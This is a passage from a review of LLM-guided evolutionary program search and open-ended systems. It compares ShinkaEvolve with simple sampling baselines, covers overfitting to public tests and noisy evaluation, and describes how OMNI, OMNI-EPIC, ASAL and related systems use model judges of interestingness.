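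Qwen3 8B is small, and Gurkan and colleagues found more convergence in smaller models and in those without reasoning, so a stronger model might need less correction. Still, both studies show that designers can partly correct an operator's bias, either through training or by having ordinary code make the choices that the bias harms most.

### Sampling without choosing the fittest parents

If a model's proposals are good enough, it may not matter much which programs a search uses as parents. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* with two methods. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then puts three of the working ones and their scores in the next prompt. It picks the three at random, regardless of score, and starts over after ten rounds.

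They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, although its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
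| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
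| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. All three methods tied on the other two. Even a tie is a good result for a method that fits in a single Python file, since ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings and a much larger code base.

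These figures could easily change if someone repeated the experiment, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem. In a separate test with a similarly bare prompt, it reached its circle-packing result in only one of three runs. The simple methods also used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas ShinkaEvolve split its calls among Pro and two weaker models. But Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour. Deliberate unfairness seems unlikely, because Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs.

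Twenty dollars was also too little for some problems. In the kissing number problem, none of the three methods got past 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. A tie at that level doesn't show how the methods would compare near the record. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which, at budgets of hundreds of dollars, a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs.

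The results were similar in other areas. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step for the machine-learning competitions in which the model used error messages to repair its programs, because almost none ran at first. Feedback clearly mattered in these competitions, although choosing parents by fitness did not seem to.

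Selection still matters in these experiments. Both methods keep the highest-scoring of hundreds of programs, which is strong selection. In sequential sampling, a program that crashes also can't become a parent, and the prompt includes the programs' scores, so the model can imitate the better one. The experiments therefore test only whether a search must also choose parents by fitness.

If it doesn't, the operator's biases matter more for designer control, because candidates that score equally well appear in roughly the proportions in which the model writes them, as in the tie-breaking formula. But Gideoni and colleagues compare only the best scores, so their results can't show whether evolution and sampling find different kinds of programs.

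### ShinkaEvolve's own tests

Lange and colleagues found that choosing parents well did help. Their ablations use circle packing and also cover two other parts of ShinkaEvolve's design.

ShinkaEvolve chooses which language model writes each mutation, mostly using models that have done well so far but sometimes trying the others. It gives a model a reward of exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1, where r is the new program's score and b is the higher of the parent's and the initial program's scores. The reward is zero if the new program scores no higher than b. Before rescaling, one improvement of 1 gives a reward of about 1.72, while ten improvements of 0.1 give about 1.05 in total, so the formula favours models that occasionally make a large advance. Using several models in fixed proportions worked better than using GPT-5-nano alone, and adjusting the proportions worked best, although Lange and colleagues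 call the advantage of adjusting them significant in one place and slight in another.

The other part rejects programs that are too similar to existing ones. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, and ShinkaEvolve compares these lists. A program with a similarity above 0.95 is probably a near-copy, and rejecting such programs improved results substantially. The model judge's extra check added only marginally to this improvement. The filter's benefit fits Gurkan and colleagues' finding that language models often return to programs they have already written.

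In the test of parent choice, the method that always mutated the initial program performed worst. Lange and colleagues take this as evidence that a search should choose parents by fitness. But this method removed feedback as well as parent choice, and every proposal had to start from the same program. AlphaEvolve's version without evolution also started every proposal from a single program. In Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling, the model writes each program from a description of the problem, so a poor starting program can't limit the results.

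This difference may explain much of the disagreement. Lange and colleagues noticed that on programming contests, ShinkaEvolve's changes often stayed close to the solution it started from. If a model tends to stay close to the program it is given, repeatedly mutating a crude program will do badly, and moving on to better parents will help a lot. Starting without a program could help for the same reason. Neither team tested this explanation directly, which would require running independent sampling both with and without the initial program.

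### What changes during a search

Comparing final scores doesn't show how each search reached its result. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches in full for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* The searches covered four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Each search ran for 100 rounds.

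A model judge sorted every edit into one or more of nine types: bug fixes, outside libraries, architecture changes, combinations of existing parts, local refinements, code removal, reorganisation, efficiency improvements and changes to numerical settings. Its labels exactly matched a person's on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a better score were 1.61 times as high for edits that improved efficiency as for other edits, and 1.55 times as high for changes of architecture. Adding an outside library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but that estimate comes from only 104 edits, and this was the one category in which the judge's labels failed the check against human labels. All three figures are also correlations. A model may add a library mainly when the library can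 fix an obvious weakness in the program, in which case asking for more libraries would not help much.

About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, often only about five rounds before. These searches do have selection, and the repetition looks like a milder version of the loops that Gurkan and colleagues found. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, and some repetition is harmless, because programs contain many short, common lines that two unrelated edits can both add. The share of repeated lines also rose during 118 of the 121 searches, which Pelleriti and colleagues treat as a sign of growing waste. Part of that rise may be automatic, because the stock of deleted lines can only grow, which makes a new line more likely to match one of them.

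The best programs were a median of six steps from the initial program in mathematics and four in programming contests, so most of the 100 rounds produced programs that were not ancestors of the winner. If each new program's parent were chosen at random from all earlier programs, the 100th program would on average be about five steps from the start, so these short lineages don't show that selection failed. Programs outside the winner's lineage can also contribute, because many of these systems include them in prompts as examples.

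Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much a success depended on luck. They took 36 programs, most of which had improved on the best score so far, and sent the prompt behind each one to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The prompt was therefore enough to reach most of the original score, but the rest depended on an unusually good sample. Elitism is useful here because it keeps such a program, which the model might not produce again.

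Another test replaced the language model with ordinary numerical tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from partway through the mathematical searches, and a language model identified which numbers in each were worth adjusting. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, then tried 24 combinations of values. It improved 22 of the programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The researchers compared the tuned program with the best one from the complete search in 15 cases, and it was at least as good in 13. On one Heilbronn problem, the complete search scored 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program from the same search scored 0.886.

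Much of the later work in these mathematical searches was therefore fine adjustment, which a numerical method can do with far fewer calls to a language model. The language model still had to write the program that the method adjusted, so the test doesn't show that informed variation is unnecessary. It suggests using the language model to change a program's structure and a numerical method to adjust its numbers. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had already done something similar by evolving programs that themselves search for good coordinates.

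### Scores that do not carry over to new tests

Selection can also do harm if the score poorly reflects what the designer wants. Programming contests are a good test of this because the search can use their public test cases, while private ones decide the ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of search and problem on the private cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that public gains did not carry over to the private cases. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

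The 30 combinations are spread over four systems, an average of seven or eight per system, so 30% may be only two or three problems. These results show that overfitting happens, but they are too few to rank the systems. Selection on public cases can also improve results on private ones. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve solutions to ten contest problems and reported an average gain of about 2.3% on the private cases.

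A search that tries many variants and keeps the highest scorer will favour variants that happen to suit the specific test cases used. This does not require a program that actively looks for loopholes, although such programs also exist.

Random noise in the score has the same effect. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model, for instance by using one call to check the answer from another. The scaffolds had to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the usual procedure, each scaffold answers the 30 questions from one year three times. The model's answers vary between attempts, so a scaffold can get a good score by luck.

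As a rough illustration, suppose 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 50% and each scaffold's 90 answers are independent coin tosses. The top-scoring scaffold would score about 62% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real answers vary less, because a model gets some questions right or wrong every time, but the search still tends to select a lucky scaffold.

The scaffolds scored more than ten percentage points lower on the next year's competition. That competition was probably harder, but majority voting, a hand-written method that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about five points. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, and majority voting did better than the scaffolds from the original searches. Lange and colleagues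 had reported that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat majority voting, and that its gains were larger on the newer competition.

To fix this, Gideoni and colleagues changed the evaluator. They scored all the scaffolds with a small initial test, then retested the best ones with more repetitions. They also compared the full range of each scaffold's results, not just the average. With this evaluator, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. The goal and the way of generating scaffolds did not change, so the improvement came from more accurate evaluation.

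### The parts that people set

People also decide which candidates a search can consider, and Gideoni and colleagues used the uncertainty inequality to show how much this can matter. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, each must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from the centre, and the goal is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible.

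In AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, used in the table above, a program chooses the weights of four terms that sum to the function. Every method improved the previous bound only slightly, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms, which they rescaled because the original scaling caused numerical errors with more than four. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation therefore improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old one did.

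Both versions used the same criterion, that a smaller bound is better, but they differed in the set of functions the program could build. In the old version, a person had limited that set for practical reasons, so no choice of parents or mutation operator could have found the better functions.

This is only one example of a better formulation, but Gideoni and colleagues support the general point with three other problems in which they made the search space smaller. For example, when they limited the radius of each circle to 0.1, all three methods found a packing with the same total of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636 because the limit lowers the best possible score. The methods reached the same or nearly the same score under each limit, which suggests that they had all come close to the best available answer. The search method may still matter on problems with a much larger gap to the record,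 such as the kissing number.

Hints in the prompt are another human contribution. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice to use circles of different sizes, and the names of suitable optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs when the prompt contained little more than the problem. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompts made no difference and four of the six runs happened to succeed, those four would include all three runs with the standard prompt one time in five. But the result agrees with Georgiev and colleagues' much wider experience with AlphaEvolve.

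The same expert prompt made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after seeing their own system's mistakes, and that the hints therefore don't suit methods that make different ones. In an earlier experiment, they gave independent sampling a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centres. With this function and 1,000 samples, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing.

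These findings make it hard to credit a discovery to a search algorithm when the runs being compared also used different prompts. They also show that advice can steer a search even if the person giving it doesn't know the answer. The function for calculating radii contains no information about where the circles should go, but it handles a calculation the model might get wrong, so the model can be used to search for positions.

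The starting program can matter just as much. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve a loss function for language models made up of many small "expert" networks. The loss trains the model to spread its work among the experts. The search began with a formula that developers already used, and the winning version kept it and added one term for experts that receive very little work. The new loss did better than the original in a model about five times as large as the one used in the search. The result is useful and easy to understand, largely because it stays close to the human design.

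In all these searches, people supplied the formulation and the evaluator, and usually the hints or the starting program too. The experiments show that these choices had large effects, but not that only a person could have made them. Gideoni and colleagues took their mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work and changed some of the formulations themselves, but they did not test whether a language model could suggest better ones. Even their improved formulation of the uncertainty inequality problem allows only functions made from eight specific terms. When they tried to add more terms, they ran into numerical errors again, so a better function may exist that none of the three methods could have found.

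## Published systems in which a model judges what is interesting

A person can write down how to score a circle packing or a mathematical bound. Some researchers want an "open-ended" search, which would keep producing new and worthwhile things indefinitely, as biological evolution and human culture have done. Such a search still has to choose which candidates to keep, and nobody has found a formula for how interesting a candidate is.

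Researchers can approximate how interesting a candidate is with two measures. Novelty is the distance between a candidate and everything found earlier. Learning progress, which applies when the candidates are tasks for a learning agent, is the recent change in how often the agent succeeds. But a search that rewards either one tends to fill up with trivial variants. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different arrangements. Each arrangement is new, and the agent can improve at each one, so both measures stay high while the agent learns nothing else.

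Zhang and colleagues propose using a language model to judge what is interesting, and call a model used this way a model of interestingness. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text may have learned the distinction without anyone having to define it.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) trains an agent by reinforcement learning on a large pool of tasks. Each task has a sampling weight that determines how often the agent practises it, based on learning progress and a language model's judgement of whether the task is interesting.

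To estimate learning progress, OMNI regularly tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck:

corrected rate = (t − r)/(1 − r)

Here t is the agent's success rate and r is the success rate of an agent that acts at random. If random actions succeed 20% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected rate is 0.5.

OMNI then keeps two running averages for each task. After each test, the recent average moves a tenth of the way towards the new corrected rate, and the gradual average moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one. The gradual average therefore lags behind, and a gap between the two means that the agent's performance is changing. Before comparing them, OMNI passes both through a function that stretches the differences between low success rates:

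f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

For example, f(0.1) is 0.50 and f(0.2) is 0.69, while f(0.8) is 0.97 and f(0.9) is 0.99. A gap between 10% and 20% therefore counts about 13 times as much as one between 80% and 90%. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two results, so a task the agent is forgetting also scores highly. OMNI turns these values into weights that favour the tasks with the most progress.

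In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and one of the test worlds, GPT-3 judges which tasks are interesting. The prompt describes GPT-3 as a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible, and lists the tasks it can already do well. For each other task, GPT-3 outputs true if it is interesting and false if not. The prompt also contains three worked examples. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as boring but collecting a drink as interesting.

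OMNI uses these answers to sort the whole pool. It puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set, prompts the model to identify which remaining tasks are boring given that set, and moves those to the boring set. It repeats this with the most successful remaining task until every task is sorted. If the agent is best at collecting wood, that task goes in first. The model might then classify collecting 2 to 10 pieces of wood as boring, and placing a table might enter the interesting set next.

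Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose a pool contains 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with equal learning progress. The agent would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting tasks without the model's judgments and 99.4% with them. Learning progress still determines how the agent divides its time among the interesting tasks, but a task that the model has called boring gets very little practice even if its learning progress is high.

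### What the language model added

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with two baselines in three worlds. One baseline sampled all tasks equally, and the other used learning progress alone. In Crafter, the pool contained 15 tasks from the game, 90 numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 stand-ins for tasks so hard that the agent always failed. BabyAI, a grid world with coloured objects, had 1,364 tasks made of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The third world, AI2-THOR, was a realistic simulated kitchen.

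The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in the kitchen.

| | Equal sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI, tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
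| AI2-THOR, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned even more of the boring tasks than the agent trained on learning progress alone, although it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can make one pickaxe has already learned most of what it needs to make two.

The Crafter result is weaker evidence that GPT-3 has a general sense of what is interesting than it looks. Zhang and colleagues defined the boring tasks as numerical repeats, and the examples in the prompt marked such repeats of a known skill as boring, so GPT-3 could have copied the rule from them. The researchers also wrote the rule by hand, as an "oracle" that gave the 15 game tasks full weight and multiplied the weight of all others by 0.001. OMNI did about as well as the oracle, so the model had recovered a distinction that a person could state in one line. The researchers note that writing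 such a rule would not always be feasible in more complex worlds and would take too much human labour to scale well, but without the rule there would also be no oracle to check the model against.

A second Crafter experiment was a better test because it added boring tasks that combined two of the game's tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and the printed examples include none of this kind. In shorter runs, the agent learned 67 tasks with learning progress alone, 96 with OMNI and 101 with the oracle. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler judge that grouped task descriptions by similar wording and treated tasks in the same group as variants of each other. It matched the language model when all the boring tasks were numerical repeats, but did significantly worse once the pool included combinations. It overestimated the novelty of combinations because a long description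 of two known skills differs from the description of either one.

The kitchen has infinitely many possible tasks, so GPT-4 invents tasks instead of sorting a fixed pool. It receives lists of what the agent can and cannot yet do, suggests three tasks, and writes the conditions a program checks to see whether the agent has completed them. The baselines drew on randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten states of the kitchen in sequence. One required the agent to hold a broken egg and then have sliced bread and a potato in the sink, whereas one of GPT-4's suggestions was to find the coffee machine. OMNI's lead of 13 tasks to 2 therefore depends partly on how easy the tasks were, and does not show how much GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting contributed.

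### A judge that misunderstood the learner

In another Crafter experiment, the task pool included synonyms, such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood" alongside "collect wood". GPT-3 marked these as boring once the agent could do the original task. Unlike a person, the agent had no way to know that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing. It received each task as an unordered set of words and had to learn each version separately. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone, while the oracle's agent learned 389.

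Zhang and colleagues then added to the prompt that the agent doesn't know the language and perceives synonyms as completely different tasks. GPT-3 now marked the synonyms as interesting, and the agent learned 393 tasks.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises this objection in general form. OMNI in effect selects tasks that a person would want to learn next, but a task that helps a person make progress won't necessarily help an artificial learner with a different design and knowledge. The synonyms are a small example. The designers could correct the problem by adding a short instruction to the prompt, because the judge accepts ordinary language. However, they investigated the judge after seeing that it performed worse than the oracle, and most designers won't have an oracle. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their verdicts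 after analysing the agent's success rates on the synonyms, so a system might be able to find such mistakes without an oracle.

Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to develop faults once a system optimises against it. For instance, if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting, the judge might stop being a good guide. They suggest collecting human ratings and retraining the judge as often as necessary.

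### OMNI-EPIC writes its own environments

OMNI can choose only among tasks that its test worlds allow. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let language models write the worlds as well. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code.

The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, starting from three descriptions supplied by the researchers. In each round, it picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. From these, a language model describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. This step resembles an informed variation operator with several parents. Faldor and colleagues show the model similar tasks rather than very different ones so that it can build on what agents have already learned.

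A language model then turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the scene, moves any platforms or doors, rewards the agent and ends the attempt. If it fails to compile, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times.

Next, a model judge compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. This second check helps because the first model was given only a small part of the archive. If the task fails, the system discards it. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of an agent that learned a similar task. The agent controls a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump.

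A separate piece of code, also written by a language model, checks whether the agent succeeded. If the agent failed, the model can change the reward or simplify the scene before the system records a failure. Faldor and colleagues point out that the agent has less opportunity to exploit the check than the reward because it doesn't train on the check. But a faulty check can still cause the system to archive a task as learned when it wasn't, and later tasks may build on it. In a study with 50 participants, their verdicts matched the check's 72.7% of the time.

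In one run with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected 1. The judge's veto therefore had little effect in that run, and the model that proposed the tasks made most of the choices about what was interesting. In one of the learned tasks, the robot had to cross a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, after agents had learned to deal with each separately. In OMNI's Crafter experiment, combining two known skills counted as boring. The bridge may well require new timing, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other, but they show how much "interesting" depends on the world and the learner.

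To measure what each part contributed, Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or all the requests for interesting tasks, including the later check. In longer runs that skipped training and assumed agents could learn every task, the full system produced a significantly wider spread of tasks than either reduced version. They measured this spread with an embedding model rather than the judge, but ran each version only three times.

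In five runs with training, the full system also led on a second measure, the number of tasks that agents solved and that a foundation model considered interesting compared with earlier ones. This result is less convincing, because a system that uses a model to select interesting tasks has an obvious advantage when a model also judges which tasks are interesting. The count kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to run the system, but agents tried only a couple of dozen tasks in the run described above, too few to show that the supply of interesting tasks is endless.

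### Three objectives for artificial life

Researchers in artificial life build simulated worlds in which simple rules can produce lifelike behaviour. The effects of small rule changes are hard to predict, so people have mostly found good worlds by trial and error. ASAL automates this search by comparing pictures of the worlds. Kumar and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2025.

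ASAL mainly uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). Similar images have embeddings that are close together, and so do an image and a caption that describes it. ASAL measures the similarity of two embeddings by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. For vectors of length 1, the similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

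Let θ stand for the settings of a simulation, z(θ, T) for the embedding of its picture at time T, and c(T) for the embedding of the prompt for that time. Kumar and colleagues define three objectives:

- Match a prompt: choose θ to maximise the average over T of z(θ, T) · c(T).
- Keep producing new pictures: choose θ to minimise the average over T of the largest z(θ, T) · z(θ, T′) for any earlier time T′.
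- Spread simulations apart: choose a set of simulations to minimise the average over θ and T of the largest z(θ, T) · z(θ′, T) for any other simulation θ′ in the set.

They call these supervised target, open-endedness and illumination. To show how each works, let a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, 1). Then a · b = 0.8, b · c = 0.6 and a · c = 0.

Suppose that c is the embedding of a prompt, and a and b are the final pictures from two simulations. The second simulation matches the prompt better, with a score of 0.6 compared with 0 for the first.

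Suppose that a, b and c are successive pictures from one simulation. The closest earlier picture to b is a, with a similarity of 0.8, and the closest to c is b, with 0.6. The average is 0.7, and lower is better. If the simulation had returned to a instead of reaching c, the last similarity would have been 1 and the average 0.9. Comparing each picture with all earlier ones also gives a worse score to a simulation that alternates between a and c, because every picture from the third onwards is identical to an earlier one, even though it differs from the one just before it.

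Finally, suppose the three vectors come from three different simulations. Their highest similarities to another member of the set are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.73. Replacing b with (−1, 0) reduces all three to 0, so the new set is more diverse.

### What ASAL found

Kumar and colleagues tested ASAL in five kinds of world. In Boids, 128 birdlike objects steer according to the positions and movements of their neighbours. In Particle Life, 5,000 particles of six types attract or repel one another. Life-like cellular automata are grids of cells that live or die depending on their current state and their number of living neighbours. Each cell has two possible states and zero to eight living neighbours, so there are 18 cases and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, including Conway's Game of Life. Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life, and neural cellular automata replace the fixed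 rule with a small neural network.

| Objective | Worlds | Search method |
|---|---|---|
| Match one prompt | Lenia, Boids, Particle Life | Sep-CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser, with 16 candidates in each of 10,000 rounds |
| Match a sequence of prompts | Neural cellular automata | Gradient descent with the Adam optimiser |
| Keep producing new pictures | Life-like cellular automata | Exhaustive check of every rule |
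| Spread simulations apart | Lenia, Boids, Particle Life | Genetic algorithm with a population of 8,192 |

In each of its 100,000 rounds, the genetic algorithm adds 32 mutated simulations to the population and then removes the 32 least novel ones. A simulation's novelty is its average distance to its two nearest neighbours.

ASAL, given the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells", found a neural cellular automaton in which a cell divides. Its search for diversity in Lenia produced forms that nobody had seen before, many of which resembled cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, the same search rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle. When a search for a prompt failed, it often seemed to be because the simulated world couldn't produce a suitable picture.

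The open-endedness score ranked the Game of Life, known for its endless variety, in the top 5% of the 262,144 rules. This is encouraging, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. The researchers used this score only on life-like cellular automata. Early experiments suggested that Lenia and Boids do not easily sustain novelty, and the researchers suspected that neural cellular automata were so flexible that a search might find novelty without meaningful structure. A person therefore still had to decide which systems the score was likely to find something interesting in.

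ASAL can also measure known worlds. Kumar and colleagues optimised a Particle Life world for the prompt "a caterpillar", then varied the number of particles and found that the caterpillar appeared only with at least 1,000. In Lenia, the embedding stopped changing when the world came to look static, which gives a program a simple way to decide when to stop.

### Letting a model choose the next target

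*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAL++, in which a person writes only the first prompt instead of all of them, as in ASAL. ASAL finds a Lenia simulation that matches the first prompt. Gemma-3, a small model that accepts images and text, then receives a video of the result and proposes the next prompt, and ASAL continues from the best settings so far.

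One version of ASAL++ optimises only for the newest prompt, while the other optimises for the whole sequence, with each successive prompt applying to a later part of the simulation. Baid and colleagues ran both versions from nine starting prompts, with eight rounds in each run. They scored novelty as 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier picture.

| | Average novelty | Average change from first to last round | Runs in which novelty rose |
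|---|---|---|---|
| Newest prompt only | 0.052 | +0.009 | 7 of 9 |
| Whole sequence | 0.049 | +0.002 | 5 of 9 |

Optimising for the newest prompt alone therefore gave slightly more novelty, but a score of 0.052 means that the pictures still had a similarity of about 0.95 to their closest predecessors. This score also covers only novelty within a simulation. The differences between rounds were larger. Baid and colleagues saw the newest-prompt version jump between distinct patterns, while the sequence version developed earlier themes. The sequence version sometimes got stuck. In a run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated "fragment" in its last four proposals.

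A person's starting idea could disappear quickly. After "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data linked pictures like Lenia's with biology. However, in the instructions they print for the sequence version, they ask for a direction that is significantly different from the past and leads to "interesting lifelike behaviour". Gemma-3 may therefore have dropped the pizza partly because it was following instructions. A run with a neutral instruction would help separate the two causes.

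### Agents that breed pictures

Picbreeder was a website, active from 2008 until about 2016, on which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people with models that can interpret images. Each picture comes from a small neural network that turns the position of a pixel into a colour. Random mutation and crossover change the network, so the foundation model acts only as the selection operator.

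An agent starts from a published picture or a random population. In each generation, it chooses one or more parents from 15 pictures, and after 20 generations it publishes a picture with a title. Other model calls rate published pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings affect which pictures later agents see. The researchers gave the agents no explicit objective. At first the agents could also decide when to publish, but they published very quickly, so the researchers set the number of generations at 20, slightly below the average for human users.

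Earle and colleagues measured how well the pictures matched 1,824 common objects, and the spread of the embeddings of the pictures and of their model-written captions. Higher values are better in each column.

| Who chose | Match to common objects | Spread of images | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model agents, with a 25% chance of a random action | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
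| Model agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

The ordinary agents found more recognisable objects than random choice did, but their pictures were hardly more varied. Adding some random actions increased the variety. Adding personality descriptions written by a language model to the agents' prompts also increased it, but spread vague, noisy pictures through the archive. More memory did not reliably help, as agents that could see one previous step did better on image spread than those that could see none, ten or twenty. Earle and colleagues found the original human archive more evocative and diverse than the agents' archive.

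In both this experiment and ASAL++, giving a model the history of the search sometimes made its choices more repetitive. Designers therefore influence what the model rates as new by deciding how much of that history to show it, even if the question stays the same.

### What the designer still sets

These systems leave different decisions to the designer and to the weights of the models.

| System | The designer sets | The models' weights settle |
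|---|---|---|
| OMNI | The world, the measure of learning progress, the judge, its prompt and examples, and the penalty for boring tasks | Which tasks are only variants of known ones and, in the kitchen, which new tasks to try |
| OMNI-EPIC | The simulator, the robot, the seed tasks, the models and their prompts | The next task, its reward and success test, and whether it is new enough |
| ASAL | The world, the objective, the embedding model and any target prompts | Which pictures match a prompt and which look alike |
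| ASAL++ | The world, the models, the first prompt and the instructions for proposing others | The later targets and how well pictures match them |
| Picbreeder with model agents | The type of picture, the mutations, the length of a session, the models and what they see | Which pictures become parents, which one an agent publishes, and their ratings |

Replacing the judge in any of these systems can change which results count as interesting, even if the prompt stays the same. If the judge takes instructions, a designer can often correct it without replacing it, as the synonym experiment shows. ASAL's objectives for novelty and diversity use no prompt, so a designer who disagrees with CLIP's judgments of which pictures look alike has to replace or retrain it, or change the objective. In the search for diverse simulations, Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained only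 on images, and then with a comparison of raw pixels. Judging the results by eye, they thought CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 and both clearly better than pixels. They conclude that the choice of foundation model doesn't seem to matter much. If so, ASAL's results don't depend on the quirks of one model, but switching models is also unlikely to fix a fault they share.

CLIP's novelty score does not capture self-replication, a central topic in artificial life. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) reports testing all 262,144 life-like cellular automata for self-replication and finding a correlation of −0.002 with ASAL's open-endedness scores, indistinguishable from zero even with so many rules. Many rules that copy patterns produce repetitive pictures, while others keep producing new pictures without copying anything. A designer who wants worlds that can support reproduction therefore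 has to specify it separately, through a coded test or a prompt such as "one cell" followed by "two cells".

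## Studies that compare model judges with people

Designers who use a model judge usually assume it judges roughly as people do. Researchers can test this by having people and the model rate the same candidates. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports such a test for a search in which language models write and score short texts.

### A search through short stories

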